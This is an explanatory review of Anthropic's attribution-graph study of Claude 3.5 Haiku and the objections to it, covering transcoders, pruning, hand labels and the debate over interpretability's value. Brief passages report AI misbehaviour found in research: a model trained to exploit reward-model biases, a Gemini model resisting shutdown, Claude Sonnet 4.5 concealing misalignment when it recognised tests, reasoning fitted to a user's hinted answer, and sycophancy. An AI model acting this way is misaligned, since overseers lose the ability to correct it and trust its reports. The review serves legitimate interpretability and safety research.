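# Objections to Anthropic's Circuit Findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku: Selected Cases, Hand-Written Labels, the "Biology" Framing and Expert Hours

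## How a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku becomes a published finding

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the calculations inside it. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published two companion papers in this field. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for drawing the intermediate steps between a prompt and the next word of a language model's answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

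"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" presents case studies of two-step factual recall, rhyme planning in poems, concepts shared across languages, addition, medical diagnosis, recognition of familiar names, refusal of harmful requests, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around such refusals). Two more case studies cover whether Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning matches its underlying calculation, and how a specially trained variant of the model pursues a hidden goal.

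Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call it a "then-frontier" model in a later joint review by researchers at Anthropic and four other organisations, and it is now far behind current models. Most of the argument is about the method, which is still in use.

That argument has four parts. The published circuits (sets of connected parts that together produce a behaviour) are selected successes. Researchers wrote their labels by hand. The word "biology" suggests more understanding than the work reached. Each graph takes an expert hours to read. To judge any of these objections, a reader has to know which parts of a published diagram come from computation and which come from a person's decisions.

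### The model and its stand-in

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and produces one new token at a time. Each token position carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and the model's layers add to that list one after another. Attention layers move information between positions, which is how "Dallas" in the middle of a sentence can affect the word that follows "is" at the end. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position. They consist of many neurons, simple units that each take a weighted sum of the numbers at that position and output a value.

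Listing the active neurons mostly fails to explain a model's answer, because neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation for this is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using units that are easier to read. These units are the features. A feature is active on few inputs and often matches a concept that a person can name, anything from a specific word to a sentiment. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million of them across all layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. In symbols:

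a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = sum over all layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations at that layer, and ŷ(ℓ) is the transcoder's imitation of the MLP output. W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights. JumpReLU returns zero for any value below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Training reduces both the squared difference between the imitation and the true MLP output and a penalty on active features. The penalty keeps few enough features active for a person to look through. In the largest Haiku transcoder, an average of 235 features are active at each token.

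Several layers of a transformer often amplify the same signal in turn. Letting features write across layers is a design choice that can shorten these chains in the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer gave a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed these into features at the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to follow, but its causal structure differs from the model's, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

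Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder's features produces the replacement model. Run by itself, it is a rough copy of the original. In a small 18-layer research model that the team also studied, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. For Haiku, the researchers report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent.

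To study a particular prompt, they close this gap in two ways. First, they measure the difference between the true MLP output and the imitation at every layer and position, and add it back as a fixed quantity. Each correction appears in the graph as an error node. Second, they record how strongly each position drew on each earlier one when the original model ran on the prompt, and hold these attention patterns fixed. They do the same with the factors the model uses to rescale its numbers between layers. The corrected version then reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly.

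The match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way inside. Both corrections also leave gaps in the explanation. Nobody can interpret an error node or trace what fed into it. Because attention is frozen, a graph can show that information moved from one position to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature active on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model singled out 1945. When Anthropic announced the work, it wrote that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts.

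### From the prompt to a graph

A person first chooses which prompt to study and which token of the answer to explain. A program then runs the prompt and builds an attribution graph, a diagram of what contributed to that token.

The graph has four kinds of node. Output nodes stand for the candidate next tokens; the program includes enough of them to cover 95 percent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Feature nodes stand for the features active at each position. Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt itself. The error nodes make up the rest. An edge from a source node s to a target node t has the weight

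A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

One feature's contribution to another is the source's activation on this prompt multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. If a source has an activation of 4 and the connection has a strength of 0.5, the source adds 2 to the target's input. A negative connection subtracts from that input. The strength w(s→t) is the sum over every direct route from the source's output to the target's input. Some routes run straight along the residual stream and others pass through attention layers, but none passes through another feature, since that would count as two edges. Because the researchers have frozen everything else that could make the relationship nonlinear, all the edges into a feature add up to exactly the input that feature received, before its threshold applies.

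For example, in one graph for the small research model, the prompt introduces a made-up body called "The National Digital Analytics Group" and begins its acronym with an N, which the model completes with "DAG". One feature in the graph promotes "DA" as the next letters. Its largest input comes from a feature for the word "digital" (0.098), the second largest from a feature for "analyses" (0.083), and the third largest from an error node (0.071), which can't be traced further.

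The connection strengths depend on the frozen attention patterns, so they hold only for the prompt being analyzed. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare the graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

Even for a short prompt the full graph can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The program ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. It then scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths, however many steps they take. If M is the table of rescaled edges, the table of total influence is

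B = M + M² + M³ + …

where M² covers the two-step paths, M³ the three-step paths, and so on. The program keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically cuts the nodes by a factor of ten and the edges by a factor of about 500.

The calculation is automatic, but the researchers chose the cut-offs by hand and call the choice arbitrary. The cut-off considerably changes what a reader sees. For another acronym prompt, a node cut-off of 95 percent left 236 nodes, the default of 80 percent left 55, and 70 percent left 27. The completeness score fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then to 0.58. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes.

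### Labels, groups and tests

At this stage the graph's features have numbers but no names. To name one, a researcher looks at passages in which it is active, from the strongest cases down to weak ones, and at the tokens it directly makes more or less likely. Some features are easy to name. One in the acronym graph responds to "digital" and "digitize" and little else, so its label is "digital". Another is active on many different tokens that share only the fact that "dag" comes next, and it raises the probability of "dag" more than that of any other token, so its label is "say 'dag'". Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, so the researcher may also look at which other features they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

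Several features in a graph often do nearly the same job. In the acronym prompt, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here. The researcher merges such features into a supernode and treats them as one unit. The team tried to automate this step with clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a LessWrong post by an outside user of these tools, describes the usual routine as grouping by intuition and refining by trial and error.

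Everything up to this point describes the replacement model. To get evidence about Haiku itself, the researchers suppress, amplify or swap groups of features in the original model and check whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts. They first run the prompt normally and record the output of every MLP layer. Then they run it again, using the recorded outputs up to a chosen layer, plus or minus some multiple of what the chosen features contribute, and letting the model run as usual beyond that layer. To suppress a group, they normally set it to a negative multiple of its original activation, because setting it to zero is often too weak to change the answer.

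Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before they measured the results of these tests, so they could not redraw a group to fit an outcome. However, the way the tests work guarantees some of the effects, so the researchers put most weight on changes in the model's output.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The paper's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin" with 98 percent probability. A person would reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from similar sentences in its training data. The output is the same either way, which makes this a good case for examining the model's internal computation.

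Lindsey and colleagues computed the graph for the token "Austin" and began reading features. Four responded most strongly to the exact word "capital". Another was active on questions about state capitals and on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. Another responded to phrases for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian and German. The researchers grouped these and a few others into one supernode, "capital".

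The researchers made a second supernode, "say a capital", for features that push the model towards naming a capital. These features vary. One promotes the capitals of U.S. states. Another promotes the capitals of countries, yet is most active on lists of U.S. states. A third directly promotes tokens that seem unrelated to capitals, but they included it because it is often active just before words such as Paris, Warsaw or Canberra.

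The "Texas" supernode groups features for various Texas-related subjects that are not specific to Dallas or Austin. One of them is active on text about law and government in Texas. The prompt has nothing to do with law, so the researchers reasoned that here the feature just helps to represent the state. They placed another feature, which is active on landmarks in central Texas, in a supernode called "say Austin" because its strongest direct effect is to promote the token "Austin". Based on the texts it responds to, it could also have fit in the Texas group. Both decisions are sensible, and both depend on a judgement about what a feature is doing in this particular sentence.

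The diagram also includes supernodes for "Dallas" and "state". In the two-step path, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some contribution from the state features, while the capital features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then jointly raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features. The graph also has an edge from Dallas to "say Austin" that bypasses Texas, which is the shortcut one would expect from memorisation. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs real two-step reasoning alongside shortcut reasoning.

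The simplified diagram leaves out a good deal, including a late-layer feature that makes "Austin" less likely exactly when it is the probable next word. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but are uncertain of their role.

The researchers then ran tests on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas and "say Austin" features and left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model still named a state capital, but a wrong one, with Albany at 34 percent and Sacramento at 33 percent. Suppressing the capital features reduced the activity of "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model completed the sentence with words that were not capitals.

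In the most persuasive test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for another state. If the model reaches its answer through a Texas step, this should change the capital it names. They drew the graph for a matching prompt about the state containing Oakland and picked out the California features. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97 percent, although Dallas was still in the prompt. They repeated the test with four other places.

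| City in the second prompt | Features swapped in for Texas | Strength of the injected features | Model's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

A memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not give these answers. The model must have something that works like a slot for the state, and whatever fills it helps to determine the capital. The three places that are not U.S. states needed a much stronger intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these places fit less naturally into the circuit. The researchers chose each intervention strength in the table.

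### What a person decides

Between the model and the printed diagram, researchers make at least six kinds of choice.

- They choose the prompt. The team had not scaled the method past about a hundred tokens, and reports satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried.
- They choose the target token. In the study of rhyme, one graph explains the last word of a line, "rabbit", and a separate graph explains the word "like" earlier in the same line. Where an answer depends on reasoning spread over several sentences, there may be no single token worth explaining.
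- They write the labels. Ameisen and colleagues report numerous mistakes of their own here, even with features for simple addition.
- They form the groups. There is no fixed rule for this, and the criterion can change with whatever is "important for the claim we are making".
- They decide which parts of the graph to draw. Diagrams usually omit features that the researchers consider boring, such as those that merely register that a prompt is about numbers, though the model needs them to answer. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the drawn part explains without the rest.
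- They decide which interventions to run, on which groups, how strongly and up to which layer. For the layer, they typically try a range and use the one with the largest effect.

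## Four positions on the study

Lindsey and colleagues disclose most of these choices, so the argument is more about what follows from people having shaped the published diagrams than about whether they did. Researchers take broadly four positions, and some hold more than one. Jack Lindsey, the Haiku study's first author, also co-wrote one of the clearest calls for judging this kind of work by objective tests.

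### Existence proofs and the microscope

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" presents its case studies as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. One well-tested poem is enough to show that a model can plan a rhyme before it writes the line, however many other poems the researchers looked at. Measuring how often the model plans would require a different sample. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but say they can't guarantee it, and they call the published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limits of their tools. They tried to settle on each case before running its validation experiments, which limits how much good results could influence which cases they published.

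Anthropic's researchers think that case studies are also the best test of their method. Their companion paper has more systematic measurements, but they judge a method by the discoveries it makes possible. They call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers haven't yet agreed on the right basic concepts, and argue that in such a field careful description has to come before general theory, as it often did in biology. Using a method heavily also exposes its faults. They don't expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best long-term way to describe a model, and think it quite likely that they will publish significantly different methods later.

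Their other main argument is that attribution graphs can reveal features nobody thought to look for. A researcher who already suspects that a model represents some concept can test for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect that concept in the model's internal activity. Such methods are "supervised" because a person has to choose the concept first. An attribution graph is "unsupervised" because it shows whatever features were active and influential. In the joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary. They compare unsupervised work to the cataloguing of finch beaks that preceded the theory of evolution, with targeted experiments to follow once there is a hypothesis.

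In the rhyme study, the team expected the model to improvise, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the end of the line to produce "rabbit". Instead, the graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the line began. The team was also surprised when it studied a model with a hidden goal, which had learned to exploit known biases in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short human–assistant exchanges they tried, whatever the topic. When they removed the dialogue format from the same texts, the feature was active in one.

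A simpler tool might confirm both findings once someone has thought to look in these places. The authors argue that thinking of where to look is often the hard part, and that it will get harder as models become more capable. Even when the outline of a mechanism is easy to guess, a testable hypothesis also needs details. A program can find some of these, such as the layer where a step occurs, by trying every option, but others have too many possibilities for that.

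Lindsey and colleagues believe that the case studies revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but they call this a "subjective answer" and admit that they neither preregistered hypotheses nor ran a blinded comparison. They could have written down the expected mechanism before drawing each graph, or given the same puzzles to researchers without graphs. The evidence for surprise is therefore mostly their own account of what they expected, and it doesn't cover every case. When they examined whether the model's written reasoning matched its calculation, they had a clear guess about the result beforehand, which they say makes the exercise easier than a real audit.

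### Judging by tasks

Many researchers who like these tools want a stricter test of their value. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Lindsey wrote the future-work section of the joint review. They note that benchmarks have driven much of the progress in machine learning but can mislead when the score doesn't reflect what researchers care about. They ask for tasks that have checkable answers and still measure understanding.

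Their main candidate is the auditing game. One group trains a model to have a secret, such as a single word or an elaborate goal, and another group tries to find it. Because the first group knows the secret, it can tell whether the second group succeeded. The hidden-goal model in the Haiku study came from work of this kind, but Lindsey and colleagues already knew the goal when they began looking for the circuits behind it. Their analysis therefore explains a known result but doesn't test whether graphs would have exposed the secret.

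Nanda and Lindsey also propose measuring the time from first noticing a behaviour to having a correct and validated hypothesis about it. Researchers could then compare graphs with probes, prompting, or reading the model's written reasoning, which would directly test the authors' claim about discovery. Graphs can produce much more detailed hypotheses than prompting, as in the study of addition, but it's not clear which practical uses need that detail.

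Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, makes this preference a general policy. The team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, partly because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. It now recommends that every project have a "proxy task", an objective task on today's models whose results would change a researcher's mind about progress towards the real goal. This is because researchers easily fool themselves with explanations that are satisfying but untrue, or true but not useful.

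The team draws this lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of the transcoder and break a model's activity at one point into features. For much of 2024 the team tried to make them reconstruct that activity more accurately with fewer active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given amount of remaining error implied. The researchers learned more when they tried to use the features. They had predicted, for example, that a classifier built from interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be largely false. Nanda (2025) reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses a researcher didn't expect, but that simpler methods beat them when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change.

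Google DeepMind partly supports the study's argument about discovery. It lists implicit planning among the unexpected findings from tools like those used in the study, and says attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has trained transcoders and can make graphs easily. But it objects to trying an elaborate method before a simple one. When its researchers investigated why a Gemini model sometimes resisted being shut down, they read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. They clarified the prompt, the model complied every time, and they ended the investigation.

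The team's favourite example of useful work comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Lindsey's team computed the difference between the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. This repaired the test even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

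Google DeepMind also has a rule that researchers shouldn't state their validation only in the vocabulary of interpretability. Researchers have weak evidence if they show that a feature has a causal effect and seems, from its examples, to represent some concept. They have stronger evidence if they change the model's activity in a specified way and its behaviour changes as predicted. By this rule, the swap that made Haiku answer "Sacramento" counts for more than any label in the diagram, because a reader can check the answer without accepting the labels.

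Performance on a task can also be misleading. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying, which could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real deception. Lindsey, whose views are reported in the same document, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. In one project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is before they found a pattern of activity associated with it. Only then could they turn the finding into a task, such as making the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind agrees that this approach has worked for Lindsey's team, but attributes its success partly to early access to new models and unusually good research judgement.

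The gap between the two teams has since narrowed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had moved from its long-term programme of fully decomposing models towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying models at other levels of abstraction. His reasons include recent incidents of unwanted behaviour that need explaining and newer models' growing ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. These reasons support doing more interpretability, but with problems chosen much as Google DeepMind recommends.

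### The case against the whole programme

Other critics doubt that mechanistic explanation will work at all. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) set out this view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in the magazine AI Frontiers seven weeks after Anthropic's Haiku study. They dispute the assumption behind the Haiku circuits, that a model's behaviour comes from mechanisms a person could follow, but don't discuss the circuits themselves.

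Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect a large AI model to be easier to explain than other complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the smallest parts up. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People can't fully explain their own decisions either. A driver may be unable to say why he picked one parking space over the next, because the choice came from countless small influences.

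The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph, which is roughly a billion times smaller. They argue that if so short a description captured the model, developers should have been able to build a far smaller model in the first place. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the exceptions. Much of a model's size exists to handle those exceptions, and dangerous behaviour is likely to appear among them, so a partial explanation would be least reliable in the cases that matter most for safety.

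This argument is strongest against a short explanation of an entire model. An attribution graph covers only one token on one prompt. But even at that scale, Lindsey and colleagues report something close to what the sceptics would predict. They say that their most consistent finding is "massive complexity", and that there is almost always more to a mechanism than the story they tell about it. They also accept much of the point about exceptions. If their methods found nothing wrong with a model, they write, that would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed the problem.

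Hendrycks and Hiscott then turn to the field's record, which they see as a series of exciting results that didn't last:

- Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, seemed to show neurons in image models that detected things such as whiskers. Many of these neurons also responded to unrelated things.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. Later tests found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values.
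- In the language model BERT, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron. With a different set of sentences, the pattern disappeared.
- A team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of its Chinchilla model involved in a single task. Those parts performed worse after a slight change in the task's format.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

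They conclude from this that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". The last example supports a narrower claim. Google DeepMind says it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority because they didn't justify the work going into them, not because they were useless.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying models from the top down instead. In representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a model often keeps most of its behaviour after entire layers are removed, which suggests that the overall organisation matters more than any single part. They would continue some mechanistic work, but with fewer resources, and would plan on the assumption that it will fail.

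The Sonnet 4.5 result fits this programme at least as well as it fits circuit tracing, since the researchers changed a broad pattern of activity without tracing any circuit. But they already knew they were looking for awareness of being tested. Top-down methods work best when researchers can name the property they are looking for, so the study's argument for tools that can find something unexpected still applies.

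Christopher Potts of Stanford University answers this type of scepticism, though not this essay in particular, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He adds that biologists have not given up on their harder task. The reply is only partly convincing. Researchers can record every number inside a network and repeat any experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with an animal. But people designed the training process, not the mechanisms it produced, so they can build a network without knowing how it works.

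On safety, Potts concedes a good deal to the sceptics. Writing before the Sonnet 4.5 work, he said he had no success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem through further training and changes to the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix it. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on behavioural testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

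In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged both the sceptics and the Haiku study. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in modern models have a meaning a person can understand. If this is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a replacement model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports one of his figures, that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the older model GPT-2 XL had just one main meaning. The same article reports Nanda's doubt that this approach can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent meaning could still contribute to something harmful in combination with others. Readable neurons weaken the claim that nothing inside a model is simple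 enough to grasp, but it remains unclear whether anyone can follow what millions of them do together.

### Replacing the reader's judgement

The remaining group accepts the graphs but objects to the way people read them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, write that all earlier circuit tracing relied on "ad-hoc human interpretation". They are concerned with what happens after a researcher has found and verified a circuit, when someone still has to say what each part does, whether the steps amount to a recognisable procedure, and whether the result applies to other outputs. Researchers answer these questions case by case, so others can't easily repeat the process or measure how well it worked.

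Arora and colleagues also question the usual evidence for a label, the passages that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes, because both focus on the position where the feature is active. When they tested neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to account for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. Even a careful person who labels a feature from nearby words could therefore miss much of what it responds to.

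Arora and colleagues' remedy is to decide in advance what a good reading would look like and then measure it. Supernodes had always been formed by hand, so it was unclear what properties a good one should have. They propose that its members should play similar roles, that no single group should contain most of the graph, and that features with opposite effects on the output should be in separate groups. They judge a description by how well a language model can use it to predict the group's measured behaviour. With rules like these, a program can do the grouping and labelling, which they consider necessary for using circuits on larger models and more examples.

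This moves human judgement to an earlier and more visible stage. Arora and colleagues still chose the three criteria and set the number of groups by hand, but anyone can apply the same rules to a new prompt and see from the scores where they work badly.

### Where they disagree

An existence proof doesn't need typical examples, but some of the Haiku study's wider statements do. Its introduction says that the model "routinely" uses several internal reasoning steps, which is a claim about frequency. Hendrycks and Hiscott care more about rare cases than typical ones, so a representative sample might not satisfy them either. For researchers who judge a tool by how well it helps with tasks, one that works on a minority of prompts can still be worth having, as long as it takes little effort to try and they can tell when it has failed.

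There is a similar disagreement about labels. Lindsey and colleagues describe theirs as "very rough interpretations" provided for convenience, and refer readers to the underlying examples for details. But most readers will only ever see the simplified diagram, where the explanation depends on the labels, so Arora and colleagues want to score the labels.

Almost everyone gives weight to interventions, but it is hard to know how far the result of a successful one generalizes. Swapping Texas for California shows that certain features affect the answer to one question, while the Chinchilla example suggests that a small change of wording can alter which parts of a model produce the answer. An intervention can also succeed without much explanation of why it works, as the subtraction in Sonnet 4.5 did.

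The positions differ on what counts as understanding. Anthropic's researchers want a true, if partial, account of how the model reached a particular answer. Google DeepMind asks whether that account lets someone predict or do something they couldn't without it, and Hendrycks and Hiscott want it to cover the exceptions as well. A graph can therefore meet Anthropic's standard and fall short of the other two.

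Whether a program can take over the reading is partly a technical question, which Nanda and Lindsey list as open in the joint review. But "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also calls interpretability "ultimately a human project", since its methods are useful only insofar as people can understand and trust them. A program that wrote accurate labels nobody could follow would not meet that standard. If people could follow the labels, the program would save time and also let researchers measure how typical the published circuits are, by running it on hundreds of prompts that nobody had selected.

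## Whether the published circuits are typical of the model

The circuits in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" went through three rounds of selection. The researchers picked prompts whose graphs they could make sense of, a program pruned most of each graph, and the researchers then drew part of what remained. Each round can make the published circuits less typical of the model's computation.

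### The prompts that work

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say the figure is hard to quantify precisely. They don't say how many prompts they tried, how they chose them, or what they mean by "satisfying". The figure is best read as an estimate by experienced users. It may be too high for everyday prompts, since researchers trying out a new tool have little reason to spend time on prompts where they expect it to fail.

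They are more specific about what goes wrong. Lindsey and colleagues list six situations in which the method gives no insight:

- No single token is decisive, because the model spreads its reasoning over sentences or paragraphs.
- The prompt is long. This is partly an engineering limit, but longer prompts can also produce graphs with more steps.
- The model goes through many internal steps. Tracing loses some information at each step, and the losses compound.
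- The prompt contains obscure names or disguised wording. The transcoder is less likely to have features for these, so error nodes dominate the graph.
- The researcher wants to know why the model did *not* do something. By default, graphs leave out inactive features.
- The answer repeats an earlier word. The graph then shows little more than an edge from that word to the output.

Much everyday use meets at least one of these conditions. If someone asks a model to summarise a report, the prompt is long, the answer repeats many of the report's words, and no single token of the answer is the obvious one to explain.

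Some of the failures also matter for safety. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

A graph that contains only active features also leaves out features whose inactivity matters to the answer. When a user asks Haiku a question, a group of "can't answer" features tends to be active unless something suppresses it. Haiku can say which sport Michael Jordan plays because features for familiar names and known answers suppress that group. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing the Jordan prompt with the same question about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This comparison works only when someone can think of a suitable second prompt.

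### When attention makes the choice

The last item on the list, repetition, comes from the decision to freeze attention. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", where the next word should be "Sally". Small transformers can solve this with induction heads, which are parts of the attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. Here the current word is the second "Aunt", so the head finds the first "Aunt" and copies "Sally".

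In simplified form, an attention head adds this to the residual stream at position i:

output(i) = sum over positions j ≤ i of a(i,j) · v(j)

Here v(j) is the information the head copies from position j, and a(i,j) is the weight it gives to that position. In the model, a(i,j) depends on the content of both positions, but an attribution graph treats it as a constant. "Sally" contributes through v(j), so it gets an edge to the output. "Aunt" affects a(i,j) by making the head attend to "Sally" rather than to "visiting" or "sad". The graph has no edge for that influence.

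Haiku's graph for this prompt has edges from features for the word "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output. It doesn't show why the model chose that word over the others. Older methods could explain this behaviour in small models, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method might count as "a kind of regression" here.

A reader can guess the missing step in the Aunt Sally example, but this is harder with the multiple-choice question about World War II. There, the model has to identify 1945 as correct and then connect it to the letter B, and the graph shows neither step.

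The researchers then looked further by hand and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The researchers suspect that the features affect where the model attends. Another possibility is that the model marks "B" and "1945" as belonging together and attends directly to the letter. They stress that much of this is conjecture. The transcoder had learned relevant features, but the standard graph still didn't show how they led to the answer.

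One of the published successes has the same gap. In the study of written reasoning, a user asks Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number and suggests an answer. The graph shows Haiku working backwards from the suggested answer to an intermediate value that would produce it. But as Lindsey and colleagues point out, the graph doesn't show why the model attends to the suggestion. The case study therefore doesn't explain what triggers the unfaithful reasoning.

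Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which their graphs were "essentially useless" because the graphs leave out attention, and they suspect that attention is the crucial step on a wide variety of prompts. They chose case studies in which this omission was not too much of a problem.

### Why the failures are not random

The readable quarter of the graphs is not a random sample, because whether a graph is readable depends partly on how the model arrived at its answer. A graph tends to be clear when a few MLP features activate one another in a short chain, but it lacks the important step when the answer depends on where the model attends. A collection of readable graphs will therefore contain too many of these short chains and overstate how much of the model's work consists of one nameable concept activating another.

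This bias doesn't always favour the paper's conclusions, so its direction has to be worked out separately for each claim. Because tracing loses information at each step, prompts that take Haiku through a long chain of reasoning are less likely to produce a readable graph. The published sample could therefore understate how much of this reasoning the model does. Lindsey and colleagues also say that several mechanisms usually work in parallel on a prompt. Selection is unlikely to have produced that finding, because they kept to fairly simple prompts and harder ones probably involve at least as many mechanisms.

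### From the full graph to the drawing

Even on a prompt that works, the reader sees only part of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues published graphs of one acronym prompt at four pruning levels:

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from the lightest pruning to the default removes 77 percent of the nodes and lowers the completeness score by 0.17. That is a good trade-off for someone who has to read the graph, but it removes many small contributions that are substantial in total, and the remaining graph shows a few strong ones producing the answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect much of a model's behaviour to come from many weak influences, and a pruned graph is poorly suited to testing this. The pruning figures come from a single prompt,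 so the trade-off could differ on others.

The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score. It measures the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt through features. For another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Most of the inputs to the important nodes came from features, but almost two fifths of the influence on the output could not be traced all the way back to the prompt through features.

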